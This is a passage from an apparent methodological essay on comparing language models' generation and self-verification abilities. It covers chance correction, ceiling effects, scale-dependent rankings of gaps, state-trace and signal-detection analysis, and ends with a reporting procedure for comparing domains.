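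Song and colleagues also looked for tasks on which models don't benefit from checking their own answers. One was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of 3,610 questions correctly, and filtering raised that by 0.3 points. The other models' gains were also close to zero. Their explanation is that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking adds almost no information.

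Davidson and colleagues suggest instead that the models had seen these facts often enough for both generation and verification to saturate. An accuracy of 41% doesn't look like saturation, so the explanation would make sense only if the model knew some of the facts thoroughly and the rest not at all. Few questions would then be mixed, and even a good verifier would show almost no gain. A useless verifier would give the same result, so the averages can't distinguish the two, but accuracy on mixed pairs could.

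The verification method may matter too. The published Natural Questions results use the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct", without any written reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6 points with one version of this method and gained 1.7 when it reasoned before scoring. The near-zero results on factual questions therefore come from the method that Song and colleagues found less stable.

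Sudoku is a more surprising case, since checking a completed grid is easy. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% of its attempts and gained nothing from filtering, while Qwen-2 72B rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. Filtering multiplied the larger model's odds of a correct answer by 3.6, and the same improvement in odds would have raised the smaller model to about 7% if the puzzles were equally hard. A floor effect can't easily hide a gain of 5 points, so the results support the team's view that smaller models lacked the reasoning needed to check a grid.

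Among the large models, the floor does affect the ranking. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points, rising from 1.7% to 7.2%, while Qwen-2 72B gained 17. Qwen's relative gap was also larger, at 21% compared with Llama's 7%. In log-odds, however, Llama's shift was slightly larger, at 1.5 compared with 1.3. Llama's filter may have been just as good but had far fewer correct answers to find.

A gap can also disappear because of training. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on their own filtered answers to GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the chance of finding a correct answer in a large batch also fell, so the model had stopped producing some correct answers that it had previously produced only rarely. That chance didn't fall when the researchers filtered with the answer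 key instead.

They suggest that the models were settling on wrong answers that their verifiers accepted. This would leave fewer mixed questions, so the gap would shrink even if the models judged the remaining mixed pairs as well as before.

### Learning to recognise a fact before producing it

To see how factual gaps arise, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts on subjects such as medicine and politics and wrote ten paraphrased sentences for each. One invented fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open-weight models, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences and tested generation and verification after each pass through the data.

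Verification consistently improved before generation. For a while, models could confirm a fact that they almost never produced when asked. The gap then narrowed as both scores approached the maximum, although Phi-4 Mini still had a gap at the end. Training loss, the prediction error that developers usually monitor, could fall steadily throughout without showing when the gap opened or closed.

The false statements may have made verification look easier than it was. The researchers' examples pair the invented drug with a real disease such as malaria. A model could reject that pairing without having learned the invented fact, and could accept the true statement because the two invented names seem familiar together. Asking about two invented drugs for the same invented disease would be a harder test, and verification might then improve later.

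After further training on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, the models' generation collapsed, while their verification fell more gradually and settled at a higher level. This reopened the gap, so a model that seemed saturated on a subject could show a large gap after training on something else.

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern on real facts from 2002 to 2024. Davidson and colleagues used closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which receive heavy, moderate and very little coverage respectively. They describe three regimes. A model with too little exposure to a fact can neither produce nor verify it. A model with more exposure can verify the fact but not reliably produce it. With enough exposure, both abilities saturate. Older events tended to fall in the first two regimes and recent ones in the third, and well-covered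 subjects reached the third regime sooner. Lottery numbers did not fully reach it for any year.

A gap near zero can therefore occur because almost all the questions are too hard for a model or because almost all are easy for it. A test on obscure medieval treaties might show no gap for the first reason, and a test on modern capitals for the second.

The choice of false statements also affects whether verification looks saturated. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a given song had held a given place in the US Billboard chart in a given week. Models were worse at rejecting a song that held that place in a nearby week, especially the week before or after, than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A test with only random songs would have put the same models closer to the ceiling.

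The experiments with invented facts produced a related failure. After the researchers changed an answer and trained the models on the new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A verification test that offered only the new answer and an unrelated false one could miss this failure.

### Correcting for chance

In the earlier example of basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4's balanced accuracy on verification was 84%, which is 34 points higher than its generation score. After subtracting the 50-point chance level from the verification score, verification is 16 points lower than generation.

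Subtraction alone creates a new ceiling, because a perfect verifier can then score only 50 points. A model that never made a mistake on either task would appear 50 points better at generation. Dividing the remainder by the distance between chance and a perfect score fixes this:

rescaled verification = (84 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 68%

Verification is now 18 points ahead of generation. Like the guessing parameter in item response theory, this correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses.

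| Method | Generation | Verification | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 50 | 84 | +34 |
| Chance subtracted | 50 | 34 | −16 |
| Chance subtracted and rescaled | 50 | 68 | +18 |

Sampling error doesn't explain the change of sign. If the errors in the published rates for generation, acceptance and rejection are independent, the 95% margins are about 8 points for the −16-point gap and 10 points for the +18-point gap, so both gaps differ clearly from zero.

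The rescaled score also relates directly to choosing between two answers. Suppose a verifier judges a right and a wrong score independently, picks the one it accepts, and tosses a coin if it accepts both or neither. GPT 5.4, which accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, would accept only the right score 70.4% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and would toss a coin the other 27.2%. It would choose correctly 84% of the time, the same as its balanced accuracy. So a is 84% and 2a − 1 is 68%, the rescaled score. Rescaling therefore isolates the verifier's contribution to the selection gain, though only for these wrong scores, which the researchers made by changing the real ones by 1 to 10 points.

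Correcting for chance also changes Davidson and colleagues' result on smaller models. They report that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, widens the gap. That finding is based on gaps averaged over shares, basketball and lotteries, without a correction for chance. The last column below adds the correction.

| Model | Generation | Verification | Raw gap | Gap after rescaling |
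|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | +28 | +1 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | +33 | −4 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | +39 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | +18 | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | +20 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | +31 | −2 |

GPT 5.4 Nano had the largest raw gap even though its verification score was below chance. It accepted 49% of true statements and 71% of false ones. Its generation score was zero partly because it often declined to answer, especially about lottery numbers, whereas no model declined to verify. Part of the apparent gap may therefore reflect the developer's decision about when the model should answer.

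After rescaling, the average gap almost disappears for every model except Nano, and the results show no sign that distillation widens it. But the averages mix subjects near the floor with others near the ceiling, so they can hide subjects where a model verifies better than it generates. GPT 5.4, for example, still has an 18-point gap on the 2013 basketball scores.

### Measuring the shortfall from a perfect choice

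The baseline also determines whether self-checking looks successful. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested two recent models on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. GPT-5.4-mini answered each problem eight times. At least one answer was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a correct answer on only 41.9%. Jain calls this shortfall a cliff and concludes that generation outpaces self-selection.

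Having one correct answer among eight is a demanding standard, because the model gets credit for its best attempt without having to identify it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a different standard and calls the gap positive whenever the chosen answer is correct more often than a single attempt. Jain's abstract doesn't state how often a single attempt was correct, but it does report that self-selection recovered 36% of the available headroom. If that headroom starts at the average attempt, whose accuracy is x, then:

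(41.9 − x) / (54.7 − x) = 0.36

This gives an x of about 34.7%. Choosing among its own answers therefore raised the model's accuracy by about 7 points, although the same result is a 13-point shortfall by the other standard. The gain amounts to about six problems, so it is weak evidence of skill at checking, but it is evidence against the claim in the paper's title.

The shortfall also grows with the number of attempts. On the MATH problems that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct would find a correct answer to 61% of problems in ten attempts, and to 98% with many more. Choosing the most common answer scored about 43%, which is 16 points above the average attempt and 55 points below the 98%. Still more attempts could widen that 55-point gap even if the quality of selection stayed the same.

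Jain also reports that the cliff widens with capability, because the model that was better at generation had the larger shortfall. The selection formula gives a simpler explanation. With two candidates, a verifier loses 2p(1 − p)(1 − a) compared with a perfect one. If a stays at 80%, this loss rises from 6.4 points at a pass rate of 20% to 10 points at 50%, then falls to 1.9 points at 95%. So a better generator can have a larger shortfall even if its verifier is equally good, though the shortfall would shrink once it solved most of the problems. Two models aren't enough to tell this effect apart from a real decline in checking.

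The study's results on outside verifiers are even less certain. On 86 problems, a stronger verifier from another model family raised accuracy by 3.5 points (three problems), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems).

### Benchmarks that models have nearly solved

In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters. A simple self-check failed to improve any of them on GSM8K. This is weak evidence that small models are poor at checking their own work, because they may have made few errors to correct. GPT-4-turbo already scored 93.6% on GSM8K in the 2024 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, and small models have improved a great deal since then.

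Near the ceiling, even a fairly accurate check can do more harm than good. Suppose a model solves 95% of the problems and revises its answer whenever the check finds a fault. If it changes 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones, it loses 1.9 points. To break even, it has to correct 38% of its wrong answers, which are probably the hardest to correct. At a pass rate of 50%, it would have to correct only 2% of them. A self-check that doesn't improve a model's score on GSM8K could therefore be useful on harder problems.

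Methods that don't involve checking have the same limit. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 models on MATH-500 and on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions. Loo argues that sampling many answers and taking the most common one is increasingly wasteful on problems that models already solve reliably.

Ceilings may also explain part of the difference between old and new models. Lu and colleagues found almost no gain when recent reasoning models checked their own answers, but larger gains when those models checked answers from other families. One explanation is that the models already check their work while solving. But a strong model's own answers also leave less room for improvement than answers from other families, many of which are weaker, so some of the contrast would appear even if the model judged all answers equally well. This can't explain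 the whole contrast, because the stronger solvers also accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family.

Measuring accuracy only on mixed pairs avoids the ceiling, but these pairs become scarce as the pass rate approaches 100%. With one pair of answers per question and a pass rate of 50% on every question, 1,000 questions yield about 500 mixed pairs, enough to measure an accuracy of 80% to within 3.5 points. At a pass rate of 95%, there are about 95 mixed pairs and the margin is 8 points. At 99%, there are about 20, and the margin of nearly 18 points is too wide to distinguish a mediocre verifier from an excellent one.

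## Whether gaps from different domains can be ranked

Suppose a model gets 95% of geography questions right with a single attempt and 98% when it writes several answers and picks one. In mathematics, picking raises its score from 50% to 60%. Both scores measure the quality of the final answer, as in the best-of-N method that Saunders and colleagues used, so picking helps in both domains. Where it helps more depends on the measure, because picking adds more percentage points in mathematics (10 versus 3) but removes a larger share of the errors in geography (60% versus 20%).

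| Measure of the gap | Geography | Mathematics | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 3 | 10 | Mathematics |
| Ratio of the two scores | 1.03 | 1.20 | Mathematics |
| Share of headroom | 0.60 | 0.20 | Geography |
| Log-odds | 0.95 | 0.41 | Geography |

More data wouldn't settle this, because every row uses the same four scores.

### Rankings that depend on the scale

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes the same problem in memory research, using an imaginary experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. The share of correct responses falls further in the second condition. A researcher who wants to know how much information people lost might report that they forget faster in that condition, but has measured only how often they responded correctly.

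Loftus drew four possible curves on which correct responses increased with information. On two of them, people lost more information in the second condition than in the first. On another, they lost the same amount in both, and on the last, they lost less in the second.

Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Here the factors are the domain and the task, and the interaction is the difference between the two gaps. An interaction is removable if rescaling the scores can eliminate it without changing their order. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, so equal gains in speed produce unequal gains in time.

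If the range covered by one positive gap contains the range covered by another on a common score, their ranking is the same on every order-preserving scale. Suppose picking raises a model's score from 40% to 80% in one domain and from 50% to 70% in another. The first gap is larger on every such scale because the range from 40% to 80% contains the range from 50% to 70%. If neither range contains the other, as in the geography and mathematics example, a researcher can make either gap the larger one by stretching the part of the scale that only it covers.

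The 40–80% and 50–70% pair is what Loftus calls a crossover, because the first domain has the lower generation score and the higher verification score. Sampling error can produce a crossover, so a researcher needs good evidence for both differences.

The direction of a single gap is more reliable than a ranking of gaps. If verification scores higher than generation on a common score, it still does after any rescaling that preserves order. This guarantee doesn't apply when the two tasks have different scores. In GPT 5.4's basketball results, for example, correcting for chance in different ways changed the sign of the gap.

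Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend the argument to all three effects in a two-by-two design: the average difference between domains, the average difference between tasks, and the interaction. Under their rule, the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the opening example, the smallest is the interaction (half the difference between the gaps), at 3.5 points, compared with average differences of 41.5 points between domains and 6.5 between tasks.

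The rule can also undermine a claim about the average gap. Suppose verification is 10 points ahead in one domain and 4 points behind in the other, and the domains' average scores are far apart. Verification's average advantage is 3 points, which is smaller than the interaction of 7 points, so whether verification is better overall depends on the scale.

Researchers can rank some gaps if they know something about the shape of the curve relating ability to scores. If scores increasingly understate differences in ability as they approach 100%, any correction has to stretch the top of the scale most. A domain with higher scores and a larger gap in points will then still have the larger gap after correction, as Loftus showed for curves that flatten out. For example, a rise from 70% to 90% is larger than a rise from 50% to 60% in points, as a share of the remaining headroom, and in log-odds.

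A larger study can sometimes show that gaps differ on every scale even without a crossover. Loftus gives imaginary scores for two factors with three levels each, which could represent three domains and three tasks measured by a common score.

| | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 3 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Task 2 | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Task 1 | 10% | 35% | 55% |

The domains come in the same order in every row, and the tasks in the same order in every column. If the gaps between tasks were equal across domains on some hidden scale, each score would reflect the sum of a task value and a domain value. Two comparisons from the table then give:

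task 3 + B > task 2 + C (70% against 65%)

task 2 + A > task 1 + B (45% against 35%)

Adding these and cancelling the shared terms gives task 3 + A > task 1 + C. But those scores are 50% and 55%, so no rescaling can make the gaps equal. The argument doesn't show which gap is larger.

Few psychologists seem to know about removable interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues found no mention of them in 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks. They also showed graphs of invented results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and staff, and only four recognised the removable interaction. In the 2008 volume of one journal, *Psychology and Aging*, they counted 66 significant two-by-two interactions and judged that only four were clear crossovers.

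Language model scores are especially prone to the problem. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* mentions yes-or-no outcomes and scales with floors and ceilings among the situations where it arises, and a benchmark score usually involves both.

One way to rank the gaps is to choose the correct scale, and the last section gave a reason to prefer log-odds for filters. Wagenmakers and colleagues, however, doubt that a single correct scale exists. They suggest trying several plausible scales and trusting a pattern more if it appears on all of them. This is sensible, but agreement between very similar scales adds little. The probit scale, which converts percentages to positions on a normal curve, gives gaps of 0.41 for geography and 0.25 for mathematics, but it stretches the ends of the range much as log-odds do.

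### One ability or several

Researchers can also test whether a single ability could explain performance on both tasks, without comparing the sizes of the gaps. State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, plots one task's scores against the other's. Each point might be one model in one domain, with generation on the horizontal axis and verification on the vertical. If one ability determines both scores, and more of it always raises them, all the points lie on one rising curve. Two points can't both lie on such a curve if one has the higher generation score and the other has the higher verification score.

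The method uses only the order of the scores within each task, so it needs neither a common unit nor a correction for guessing.

Davidson and colleagues' averages for six models fit a single curve that never falls, because the models rank in the same order on generation and verification. One ability could therefore account for every score, even though the raw gap shrinks from 39 points to 18 along the curve. Zhou and colleagues give only three approximate figures, but these also fit such a curve, even though the gap in mathematics fell from +30 points to −5.

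Neither result proves that there is only one ability. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, point out that two abilities look like one if everything the researcher varies changes them together. Larger models tend to be better at both solving and checking, so comparing small models with large ones is a weak test.

A better test would vary something that might affect one task more than the other, as Davidson and colleagues did when they taught models invented facts and then trained them on unrelated ones. Plotting verification against generation for both phases would show whether the models followed the same curve while forgetting as they had while learning. If verification were clearly higher during forgetting than during learning at the same generation score, a single ability would not be enough to explain both scores.

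A break in the curve is also ambiguous. According to Dunn and colleagues, it can mean either that more than one ability is involved or that more ability sometimes lowers a score. The second can happen in verification, since Land and Bikel found exam questions on which stronger models converged on the same tempting wrong option. Leniency causes a related problem, because accuracy is usually highest when a verifier is neither very strict nor very lenient. Dunn and colleagues prefer measures that move in one direction as leniency rises. For verification, this means plotting the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

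Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, object that the method doesn't require a rising curve, because changing a single parameter traces a curve of some shape whether or not it rises. This makes the method more general in principle, but a study of ten models in two domains has only 20 points, and some winding curve will pass through almost any 20 points. Ashby and Bamber also warn that the method counts the parameters that vary, which may not equal the number of separate systems, since two varying parameters could belong to one checking process or to two.

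When two domains produce separate curves, researchers can compare the curves without measuring a gap. Suppose models with a 50% generation score reach 82% on verification in mathematics and 70% in geography. At that level of generation, the models verify answers more successfully on the mathematics test, whatever scale is used. That could still be because the wrong answers in mathematics were easier to spot.

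### Yes/no judgements and two-way choices

That comparison works only if verification has the same format in both domains. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, shows how much the format matters.

Suppose candidate answers give the verifier varying amounts of evidence that they are correct. The verifier's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for correct answers and the average for wrong ones, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 1 and the verifier accepts everything above the midpoint between the two averages, it accepts 69% of correct answers and rejects 69% of wrong ones.

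If the verifier sees a correct and a wrong answer together, it can pick the one with more evidence. The average difference is still 1, but the difference between two noisy amounts has a standard deviation of √2, so the verifier picks correctly 76% of the time. The general formulas are:

yes/no accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

two-way accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recommend the second formula for comparing results from the two formats.

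| Sensitivity (d′) | Yes/no judgement, unbiased | Two-way choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 7 points |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 8 points |
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 5 points |

A researcher who used yes/no judgements in geography and two-way choices in mathematics would measure accuracy 7 points higher in mathematics, even if d′ were 1 in both domains.

Leniency increases the difference between accuracy on yes/no judgements and accuracy on two-way choices. With a d′ of 1, a verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers rejects only 26% of wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is about 60%. Its accuracy on two-way choices would still be 76%. If a model is more lenient in one domain, yes/no judgements make it look less able to tell right from wrong there.

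The formulas can also change how we interpret a published score. GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of right basketball scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.0 and a predicted two-way accuracy of 92%. The 84% figure in the last section assumed that the model could use only its yes/no verdicts, while the 92% figure assumes that it can also tell a strong yes from a weak one. Asking the model to choose directly would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

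The formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed, with equal spread for correct and wrong answers. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread particularly doubtful, and it can't be tested with yes/no verdicts. Landy notes in *Signal Detection Theory* that people choosing between two options often favour one position. Showing each pair in both orders guards against the same bias in a model.

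A graded rating avoids most of these assumptions. The verifier rates each answer, for example with the probability it assigns to "Yes", and the researcher measures the share of pairs in which the correct answer is rated higher than the wrong one. Landy shows that this share equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots correct answers accepted against wrong answers accepted at every level of leniency. Both answers in a pair should come from the same question, as they do in best-of-N selection.

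Even if both domains are tested in the same format, their ranking may change in a different format. Song and colleagues reported significant non-overlap between the verification methods they used.

Using d′ does not remove the problem of ceilings either, because d′ is infinite if a verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects some wrong ones. A common remedy is to add half a trial to each count of accepted and rejected answers. A verifier that accepts 20 correct answers out of 20 then has an adjusted acceptance rate of 97.6%, and one that accepts 200 out of 200 has a rate of 99.8%. If both reject the same share of wrong answers, the second has a d′ about 0.8 higher only because its test was longer.

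### Matching the domains

Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest matching to get results that hold when scores are rescaled. To compare forgetting in older and younger people, a researcher could first find how long each person has to study to recall half the words after an hour, and then vary the delay. For language models, the equivalent is to keep only questions with similar pass rates in both domains. If both domains have a 50% generation score, the one with the higher score after picking has the larger gap on any order-preserving scale.

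Wagenmakers and colleagues call results of this kind borderline because they depend on the starting scores being equal. Failing to find a significant difference between the scores doesn't show that they are. Both the average and the spread of pass rates have to match, or one domain may have more mixed questions than the other. Even then, matching controls only for how hard the questions are to solve, not for how plausible the wrong answers are.

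Regression to the mean can also make a match unreliable when it is based on only a few answers per question. Suppose 90% of geography questions have a true pass rate of 90%, and the rest have a rate of 50%. In mathematics, 90% of questions have a true pass rate of 10%, and the rest have a rate of 50%. A researcher samples four answers to each question and keeps the questions with exactly two correct answers, so the kept questions have a measured pass rate of 50% in both domains.

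The questions that pass this filter have average true pass rates of 72% in geography and 28% in mathematics, so the two sets differ greatly in difficulty. As with difficulty bands, fresh answers would reveal the problem.

Matching also changes what the result is about. Suppose each domain has 1,000 questions with well-measured pass rates:

| Pass rate | Geography questions | Mathematics questions | Most that can be matched |
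|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 20 | 450 | 20 |
| 20–80% | 80 | 400 | 80 |
| Above 80% | 900 | 150 | 150 |

The researcher can match at most 250 questions per domain. Only 80 of those are in the middle band, where mixed pairs are most common. Those 80 are 8% of the geography test and probably concern obscure places, so the result describes geography questions that this model answers correctly only some of the time. A stronger model might get nearly all of them right, and the researcher would then need a different set. Zhou and colleagues accepted a similar restriction when they matched questions across generators.

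Weighting the questions avoids discarding any, but it can make the result depend too much on a few. To give the geography test the same mix of difficulty as the mathematics test, the researcher would have to make the 20 hardest geography questions count for 45% of the result.

If the domains' solving rates barely overlap, a ranking based on extending a fitted trend can depend on the choice of curve. Suppose one model solves 92% of geography questions and scores 97% on verification, and another solves 97% and scores 99%. In mathematics, a model solves 60% and scores 81%. Extending a straight line through the two geography results predicts a verification score of 84% at a 60% solving rate, which makes mathematics look harder to check. Extending the trend in log-odds instead predicts 78%, which makes mathematics look easier. No geography result is close enough to 60% to show which prediction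 is better.

Researchers can create overlap in difficulty by writing harder geography questions or testing weaker models, but both change what the study can claim. Harder questions may test different knowledge, and what holds for a weak model may not hold for a strong one. If neither option suits the study's purpose, they should describe each domain separately and not rank the gaps.

### Practical gains and abilities

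Many users don't need any of these corrections. Suppose a company has to answer 10,000 questions in each domain from the opening example. Picking produces 300 more correct answers in geography and 1,000 more in mathematics. The company doesn't need the log-odds to decide where to start. If picking costs the same in both domains, it should start with mathematics, unless a wrong answer in geography costs more than about 3.3 times as much as one in mathematics.

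Loftus argued that the probability of a correct response is interesting only for what it reveals about some part of a theory. That makes sense for a memory researcher, but a company may care about the number of correct answers for its own sake. Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to conclusions about the observed scores, only to treating those conclusions as findings about the process behind the scores.

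A practical comparison should use the questions people ask, even if one domain is much easier. Matching would remove a difference in difficulty that a company has to deal with. Zhou and colleagues measure the gain in a suitable way. They discard the answers that the verifier rejects and calculate the change in accuracy for each question. If the verifier rejects every answer to a question, they keep the original answers, so the method can't improve its score by skipping hard questions.

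They also found cases in which GPT-4o was no more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, including problems at both extremes of difficulty. This matters to anyone paying for GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence that the two models are equally good at checking, because ceiling and floor effects can hide a difference between them.

A claim that models are better at checking mathematics than geography is about ability, so it needs a comparison matched for item difficulty. Ranking domains by ability can reasonably give a different order from ranking them by how much a model gains from checking. A model might be better at spotting mistakes in geography but gain more from checking in mathematics because it makes more mistakes there.

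### A procedure for comparing two domains

A study of two domains could report its results as follows.

1. **Purpose.** State whether the ranking is about practical gains or ability, and choose the main measure before seeing the results. For practical gains, use a realistic mix of questions and report the gain in points, along with the number of errors removed per 1,000 questions.

2. **Sampling.** Draw about 64 answers to each question, and use separate answers to measure difficulty and to score generation.

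3. **Format.** Use the same verification format, number of options, instructions and kind of candidate answer in both domains. Set the token limit high enough for both tasks, and show each pair of answers in both orders. If the formats have to differ, convert the scores to a common measure and state the assumptions.

4. **Original scores.** Publish the generation and verification scores for each domain, the shares of correct and wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and the number of questions. Readers can then calculate whichever gap they need.

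5. **Scale.** On a common score, report each gap in both points and log-odds. If the two measures rank the domains differently, claim only the direction of each gap. Claim that a ranking holds on every scale only if one gap covers the other, with good evidence at both ends.

6. **Several models.** Plot verification against generation for every model in both domains, and mark any pairs of points that break a single rising curve. Include models from different families, and if possible some that have had extra training in only one of the tasks.

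7. **Matched questions.** For a claim about ability, report how many questions matched, what share of each test they represent, and their pass rates in fresh answers. Then give the verifier's accuracy on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, with a margin of error. With 80 matched questions per domain and one pair from each, accuracies of 82% in mathematics and 74% in geography differ by 8 points, with a margin of about 13. A study with that result should report that it could not rank the two domains.
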